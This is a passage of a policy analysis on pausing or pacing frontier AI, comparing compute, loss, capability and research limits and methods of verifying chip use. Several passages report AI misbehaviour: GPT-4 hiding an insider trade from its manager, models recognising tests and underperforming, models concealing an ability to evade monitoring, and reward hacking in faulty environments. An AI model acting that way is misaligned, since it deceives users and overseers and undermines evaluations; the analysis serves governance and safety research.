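The objection is therefore strong against a pause that covers only large training runs. In the extreme case, developers would return to the old trend as soon as the pause ended, so the pause would have delayed the intermediate models, which researchers could have studied, but not the most dangerous ones. Developers would also have more chips to run copies of the new model, which matters if large groups of agents are dangerous.

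In practice, the jump would probably be smaller. Developers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training. Governments could also end the pause gradually. If they let the permitted size of a training run triple every six months, a 56-fold increase would take about two years.

MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research as well as training, which answers much of the overhang objection. But it would track new chips rather than stop their production, so the overhang would still grow, though more slowly. The danger would be greatest if the treaty collapsed, because governments could no longer raise the limit on training in steps. A collapse after ten years could cause a larger jump in capabilities than one after two.

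Pacing creates a smaller overhang because companies keep training new models. It would still create one if a company spent years at a capability limit while its researchers improved their methods and its data centres grew.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from the models of the time. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would not have restricted chip production or most research. On the figures above, the largest possible training run would therefore have become about 2.7 times as effective by the end of the pause. Developers could probably have made up much of the lost time, which also supports Amodei's conclusion, though he doesn't make this argument.

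Amodei's own reason is weaker. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback could train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Those systems were much simpler than GPT-4, yet companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

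Models in 2023 could also deceive people under the right conditions. That November, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described an experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated investment portfolio. Under pressure to make money, it traded illegally on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Researchers could have studied this behaviour during a pause, but they couldn't have used GPT-4 to learn how thousands of capable agents might cooperate on a hack lasting days.

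Some useful work doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Legislators need time to write laws, engineers to build ways of checking chips, and universities to train researchers. Six months in 2023 could have been as useful for this work as six months now, but few governments were ready to use them. Their first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, took place more than seven months after the letter.

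## What an agreement should limit

A slowdown gives alignment researchers useful time only if it limits whatever makes AI dangerous. Nobody can measure that directly, so negotiators need something else to limit. The main candidates are the computation used in a training run, pretraining loss, a model's measured capability, the share of AI research done by AI, and research itself. The choice matters because developers will put their effort into whatever an agreement does not limit.

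### Training computation

Developers have to plan the computation for a large training run in advance, and the run needs chips that inspectors can count. A compute threshold can therefore block a model before it is trained, without anyone having to judge what it would be able to do. Four of the treaty proposals would each ban training above a certain amount of computation. The times below assume that each chip runs at 40% of its top speed.

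| Proposal | Strict threshold | Time for 30,000 H100s to reach it | Would it stop a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 1 day | Yes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" | 10^25 FLOP | 10 days | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 years | No |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 years | No |

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. The two highest thresholds would not have blocked any of these models, and Anthropic could have used ten times as much computation on each without breaking the rule. Even the 10^25 threshold might have allowed a few. A reply to backslashN on LessWrong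 pointed out that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

The disclosure is about single training runs. A company also uses a great deal of computation for experiments, which a per-run threshold does not limit. This may be why Kaplan could publish the figure and still describe compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

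Developers could also stay under a threshold by dividing the work. They might train a model in several stages and report each one as a separate run, or train a small model to imitate an existing large one. A rule can deal with this by counting all the computation behind a model, including what went into the models it learned from, but inspectors then need records going back years. Computation used after training is harder to cover, because a training threshold doesn't count the extra computation that reasoning models use when they work longer on a question to give a better answer.

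### How better methods weaken a threshold

A fixed threshold gets weaker as methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better methods make a given amount of computation about six times as effective each year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 6 × 6 × 10^24 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at today's efficiency. MIRI's draft assumes a threefold gain, and MIRI's later analysis suggested that it might be 60-fold:

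| Gain each year | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Time until it matches 10^26 FLOP today | Threshold needed after two years for the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years | 2.8 × 10^20 |

If governments kept lowering the threshold, with a sixfold gain it would drop below 10^22 FLOP in the third year, and MIRI's draft lets anyone train below that level without permission. More people would also have enough chips to break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as violations need less computation.

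Some proposals restrict research as well as training, because 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model in ten years than it does now if researchers found better methods. MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that leads to these methods, and *A Narrow Path* would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems.

A proposal called Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. As backslashN describes it, developers could safely publish their methods because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. That works only while dangerous training needs a large cluster. Because of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN fears that smaller clusters may soon be enough, if they aren't already.

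The sixfold estimate may overstate how fast a threshold would weaken during a real halt. Researchers find many improvements through large experiments, and some improvements help only in large runs. A ban on large runs would probably slow the search for better methods even if research stayed legal, though nobody knows by how much.

### Pachocki's common limits

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't weaken as methods improve, because better methods lower the loss just as more computation does. If a developer finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with half the computation, a limit of 0.70 still applies. This is the main attraction of the common limits that Pachocki proposed in November 2026. He argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from progress in prediction, so loss can serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit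 on AI*, reports Pachocki's view that loss has remained a reliable guide while ordinary tests became outdated within months.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Developers could reach that range soon. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. At that rate, a developer would get from 0.76, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take almost three years.

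He asks developers to have shared norms by the time they first use such models. These norms would cover how to evaluate the models and look for holes in their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers should also agree on a first limit and on the safety milestone they must reach before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit and milestone.

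The milestone may be harder to agree on than the number. If the rule only requires a better monitor, each developer can decide that its own monitor qualifies. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. The number is uncertain too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so a limit of 0.70 could be much too strict or much too lax.

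Developers also need to measure loss in the same way. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,500, the average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. The second model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.70, although it is no better at prediction. Davidmanheim says Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. One way to adjust is to have every company use the same text and divide the total loss by its number of characters.

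### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, sets out his examples, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
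| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models gained ten points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 and o3 are stronger evidence against limiting loss, because loss ranks them in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

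Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Sometimes they might be unable to tell whether a company had cheated. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also change the loss.

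The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises. It has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report. A model that earns rewards in a faulty environment by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI less safe even if every company obeyed it.

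Larsen and colleagues think the pretrained models that companies already have may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build even more capable systems without breaking a limit on loss. They still support Pachocki's proposal because they expect it to delay some progress, and they think other limits will be easier to add once companies have accepted one real limit.

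Kaplan would still track loss but combine it with three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These could work alongside Amodei's waiting period for new models. A combination is harder to game than a single number, because if a company moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its capability scores would rise even if its loss stayed the same.

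Any of these limits would have to cover models that companies haven't released. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### Measured capability

A limit on capability would have treated o3 as more advanced than GPT-4.5, and it would count progress from any source. But nobody can measure a model's capability until at least part of its training is over. Developers could test a model at intervals and stop training when it reached the limit, but by then a system close to the limit would already exist, and a spy could steal it.

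Scores can also understate what a model can do. A developer might train a model to fail certain questions, or test it without the tools and extra working time that customers will give it. A model that recognises a test might underperform without anyone asking it to. Outside testers can try to draw out hidden abilities, but if they fail, they can't be sure the abilities aren't there. This is especially a problem for Kaplan's measure of whether a model can evade monitoring, because a model that is good at evasion may also be good at hiding that ability.

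An agreement that limits capabilities would also have to specify which ones to measure. A regulator can't tell from an overall score of 150 whether a model can attack a power grid. Separate limits on hacking, biological weapons and other dangerous skills would be more informative, but they would cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Pachocki gives this as an argument for measuring loss, since there may be no tests yet for the next transformative abilities.

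### The share of AI research done by AI

A limit on AI's part in AI research would address recursive self-improvement directly. Anthropic published a way to measure AI's part in September 2026. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At level 4, AI leads the work, doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervise, and at level 5 it works entirely alone.

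Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the 26% figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months would be a useful warning, but the measure would make a poor limit on its own. AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds that work up. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up its progress. A company could also lower its reported share without using AI any less. If a rule counted tasks and AI led 26 out of 100, the company could split each of the other 74 in two and report 26 out of 174, or 15%. It could also keep a task below level 5 by having an employee approve results without really checking them.

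According to *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no common method, so their figures aren't comparable, and that a Claude model rating Claude's work may make the same mistakes as the model it rates. Outside evaluators could do the rating instead, but they would need access to a company's internal messages and work records.

The speed-up itself, one of Kaplan's proposed measures, is closer to what matters but very hard to estimate precisely. According to Mowshowitz, METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had set the limit at twice the earlier rate, METR could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

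### Research itself

A limit on research would slow improvements in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and keep unused methods from piling up. Larsen and colleagues consider this buildup, or overhang, a serious weakness of limiting loss alone, partly because a spy could steal the methods companies had discovered. They would therefore limit progress in pretraining methods as well as the training of new models.

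Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the computing power companies use for research on making AI more capable. This avoids having to specify which ideas people may not pursue, as an outright ban would. Each company would record what its chips were doing and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share of its computing power that went to this research. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses much of the freed computing power to serve more customers. The company would lose less money than if its chips sat idle, which should make the limit easier to accept.

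A limit on the share of a company's computing power used for research would have to keep tightening to have the same effect. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would leave researchers with 30% of the computing power they had. But if the company's total grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for sales of new chips, researchers would be back to their original amount in about 16 months, though they would still have less than without the limit. A cap on the absolute amount used for research would avoid this problem but would be stricter on fast-growing companies. Under either limit, a company would have chips it could switch back to research if the agreement collapsed.

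The easiest way to cheat would be to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. Their rule would discourage some valuable safety research, while a looser one would let companies describe most of their reinforcement learning as alignment work. A company could also rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of its accounts.

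An agreement could also require companies to devote a minimum share of their research computing power to safety. According to 胡, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety work in one week of July 2026. A company could meet a minimum higher than that by running large experiments of little value. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's point that safety research often needs less computation than training frontier models.

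A limit on computing power also does little to stop research that needs very few chips. A researcher can have an important idea, test it on a small model and explain it to a colleague in an afternoon. MIRI's draft would make some of that work illegal. Dean and Larsen's limit would leave people free to think and publish, but it would let some progress continue.

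## Whether compliance can be checked

A government that agrees to limit its AI developers will want to know whether other countries are doing the same. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: making sure monitored chips are used only as permitted, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. An agreement needs all three, because a developer who wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Existing proposals concentrate on the first task.

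### Checking what a known chip has done

A data centre training a medical model looks much like one training a model to break into computers, since both use the same hardware and differ only in their code and data. The owner could show inspectors the code, the data and the finished model, but these are its most valuable secrets, and an inspector from a rival country might copy them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way round this problem. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A company can therefore hand over a hash now and prove later that it hasn't altered the file. The scheme has five steps:

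1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. It stores the hash of that copy where the owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a full record of each training run, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the stored hashes.
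4. The owner loads the record into a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These computers confirm that the record matches the hashes, then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If the record is true, each stretch should end with almost the same model as the next saved copy.
5. The same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by adding up its computation or testing the finished model. Inspectors learn only the result.

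Inspectors need to examine only enough chips to make it likely that at least one was used in any forbidden run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month. By Shavit's formula, they would need to examine about 770 chips a year if the limit was 10^25 FLOP. They would need to examine about 7,600 with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. The formula covers runs that reach at least twice the limit.

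Shavit assumed a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. About 232 inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on them, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

Re-running a stretch of training is the least certain step. Chips introduce tiny random differences, so the repeat never matches exactly, and researchers have fooled early versions of the test with false records. One safeguard is to make the owner commit to the training data before the run begins. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, where a model produces much of its own data during training. Shavit saw no obvious solution in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

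### Readings from outside the chip

Re-running the declared work can confirm that the owner did it, but not that the owner did nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. After interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that states could eventually be confident in such checks. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

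Power use is an obvious thing to measure, since every operation takes energy and a meter can sit outside the owner's equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that inspectors can learn little from a meter alone, because the energy an operation takes varies a great deal. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, they could in the best case limit hidden work to about 6% of a machine's capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 6% of top speed is 6 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in two days. Power readings would be more useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which would take more than six months to reach at that rate.

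Inspectors can also use electrical measurements to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of permitted activity (answering users' requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

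This is the most encouraging experiment so far, but it used one chip and a small model. It also depends on inspectors having a complete and accurate recording of permitted activity. If the owner corrupts that recording, the program can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at that frequency, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 alarms a day. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unclear result first with questions, then with an investigation, and only later with a demand that the owner pause its chips.

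Network taps would let inspectors check what goes in and out of a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every cable to the outside world and compute hashes of all the data passing through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and ask the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand was false, checking 3,200 random records would expose at least one false record about 96% of the time.

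Such a tap wouldn't stop the owner from training a secret model, but it would make it very hard to send the model out through the cables. Inspectors would still have to watch the building. Taps between the chips themselves would reveal more about the training, but chipmakers would have to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips.

### Security built into the chip

A chip can also record its own activity. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software, and that software could log every job. A second feature, Confidential Computing, processes encrypted data in a protected part of the chip and signs a certificate showing which program ran. Two parties could then agree on a test, run it on a secret model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops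 privacy software.

These features could give inspectors the most exact information, since they wouldn't have to guess from outside what a chip was doing. But the features aren't ready for a treaty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Confidential Computing on AI chips didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Security is also a problem, because researchers with little money have repeatedly broken similar protections made by leading companies, and a government with unlimited physical access to a chip could do more. Manufacturers often can't fix security flaws in chips they have already made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

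| Method | What inspectors could learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and interviews | Whether registered chips are present and staff accounts agree | In use for nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Re-running declared training | Whether the owner's record is true | Early versions, which researchers have fooled |
| Power and current sensors | Whether a chip did undeclared work | Small experiments |
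| Taps on outside cables | Whether the data going in and out fits the declared work | Design |
| Taps between chips | Whether the chips' communication fits the declared work | Design that needs new hardware |
| Security features in chips | Which code and model ran | On sale in a limited form, but not secure against a state |

The simplest ways to check compliance rely on the people who work on AI projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If those projects had been forbidden, any of the contributors might have reported them or contradicted a colleague in an interview. But a government could choose a smaller and more loyal team for a secret project, and companies could also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

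If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, they can require the owner to switch them off, then check that they stay off. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already manage the first task. But without better technical methods, an agreement enforced this way would also deprive people of AI that it was meant to allow. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would start on site and visit less often as chips became able to report reliably on themselves.

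### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore count chips at a few plants.

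In Shavit's scheme, inspectors or cameras would watch the production lines and follow the silicon wafers to the plants that cut and package them. Each finished chip would have a permanent number, and an international register would record its owner and every later sale. If chips went missing in transit, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen owners to confirm that they still had their chips. Governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't monitor, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

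Current export controls show what happens without such a register. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s, a tenth of them working together could complete 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours. A treaty might do better, because China would help enforce it instead of benefiting from the smuggling. But even a small amount of smuggling can matter, since the smuggled chips are only about 2% of the world's frontier AI chips.

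The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. One option is to have the chip answer a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This check narrows down where the chip is without revealing what it is doing.

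The industry disagrees about whether the bill's requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says the company's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which didn't respond to questions about his account.

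Negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence law, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, points out a weakness in the version that a House committee passed in March. That version allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might know when to expect one. The officials who write the detailed rules could correct this. But the bill covers only chips that go abroad, and a treaty would also have to track those that stay in the United States.

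### Finding chips that already exist

Tracking chips from the factory doesn't help with the millions already in use. Most owners would probably declare theirs when an agreement began, but Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding some. The problem remains as factories make more chips, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

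Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to look for AI chips. There were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Epoch AI had located facilities holding about 3 million of them (15%), although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but not necessarily to a location. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

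Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, because its cooling equipment is visible from above. Those chips could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, where a cooling tower would be unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have one. In one public test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was too small to show that smaller sites are impossible to find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

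The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, with each chip running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. At 50%, the largest site would need a little over two days. MIRI's own estimates are even shorter because MIRI also assumes 8-bit numbers.

| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
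| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months |

A developer could therefore already break MIRI's limit at a site that satellites might miss. Smaller sites are harder to identify because more buildings resemble them. About 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and many shops and offices have a similar power supply. Electricity companies might notice unusually steady demand, but some factories and refrigerated warehouses also use power steadily. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them.

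These limits explain why detection would be the first of the three tasks to fail as dangerous AI needs less computation. If better methods cut that computation to a third each year, a three-day job that now needs 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,100 in two years. With a sixfold improvement each year, it would need about 280. Inspectors could still check a registered chip or follow a new one from the factory, because both tasks deal with chips one at a time. Those tasks would become more expensive, but inspectors would know which chips to check.

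All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could make it harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Whistleblowers and spies would be more useful than satellites for finding a hidden site.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to permanently prevent people from reaching a fixed level of capability. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced models, so that society has time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is a more realistic goal for detection, because a secret site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would give investigators much longer to find it. But some of Anthropic's best recent models needed less than 10^26 FLOP, so this advantage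 is shrinking even at the frontier.

### Checking limits on research

Research that needs few chips would be especially hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring.

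Researchers still have to test most ideas in large models, so Scher would check for compliance at that stage. Inspectors or an AI system would review the code for unfamiliar methods before a large training run. Someone might invent a better method in secret but would have to reveal it to use a monitored data centre, though the review wouldn't stop anyone who had a large secret data centre.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, most aimed at secret projects or at organisations with the skill to do banned work. Some are ready to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects because of their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, similar to the embedded evaluators Amodei wants in AI companies. The Chemical Weapons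 Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, though none has done so.

Other measures need more development. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than using human readers. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody could trick it and that it wasn't helping to hide something. After the attack on Hugging Face, the possibility that it would help hide something is a practical concern. Testing new models for unexplained improvements is easier, but models increasingly recognise tests, and inspectors can't tell from a better score which method caused it.

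Some of the measures would be very intrusive. Researchers might have to use computers that recorded their work, register projects in advance and submit papers for approval before publication. Computer scientists often share their code publicly while still working on it, and many would have to stop. Automated filters would have to examine every prompt and response to make sure that nobody used existing models for banned research. Many AI companies already do this to catch criminals, but they don't have to prove to a foreign inspector that they have checked every conversation.

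Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials might block harmless work. Automated checks would reduce the intrusion if a person saw only the suspicious cases. A government could also start with the least intrusive measures. Whistleblower programmes threaten privacy very little, and Scher thinks they and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. Polygraph tests are intrusive, and scientists haven't established that they work reliably for screening staff.

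A ban might also work reasonably well without catching everyone. Most companies and researchers obey the law, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This guess depends on people believing that governments will enforce the ban.

It also assumes that people do the research. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy, and inspectors would have to know where they were running. If AI systems could do all the work, a secret laboratory would need a data centre but almost no scientists, and the only people able to report it might be those who kept the computers running.

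## Whether governments would join an agreement and keep to it

A government that can check on its rivals still has to want an agreement, and it needs time to react if one of them cheats. That time depends partly on how far ahead it is. In 2025 MIRI estimated that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's, so the gap has hardly changed since.

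### How long a leader could pause alone

A seven-month lead doesn't necessarily mean China would catch up in seven months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that a follower advances both by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by reading papers or studying products. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It is fastest when the leader is far ahead, because there is more to learn.

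Suppose the follower is 30 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that pace it would reach the leader's present level in six months. But if the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. When it is 15 points behind, diffusion adds only 2 points a month, for a total gain of 3. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

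In general, if the follower's own research adds a points a month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month and the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. For a seven-month lead, the formula gives these times:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Time to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 50% | 10 months |
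| 80% | 14 months |
| 90% | 18 months |

Nobody has measured what share of Chinese companies' progress comes from American ones. Gan worked backwards to a share of 81% from a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, both taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements. MIRI's six months may therefore be too pessimistic, but only if Chinese companies do get most of their progress from American ones.

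Gan also simulated what happens if only the leading country restrains itself. When both countries raced, the chance of catastrophe was 80%. It fell to 29% if the leader stopped for 12 months and did safety research instead. But two milder domestic rules raised the chance of catastrophe, to 97% with a ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's own AI and to 87% with a requirement that researchers use older models. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, and let a less careful follower catch up. The second rule resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants in American law.

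These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, and racing leaves 99%.

### When cheating stops paying

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and they share control equally unless one gets ahead in secret. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing takes 0.8 off a country's total, and pausing takes off 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

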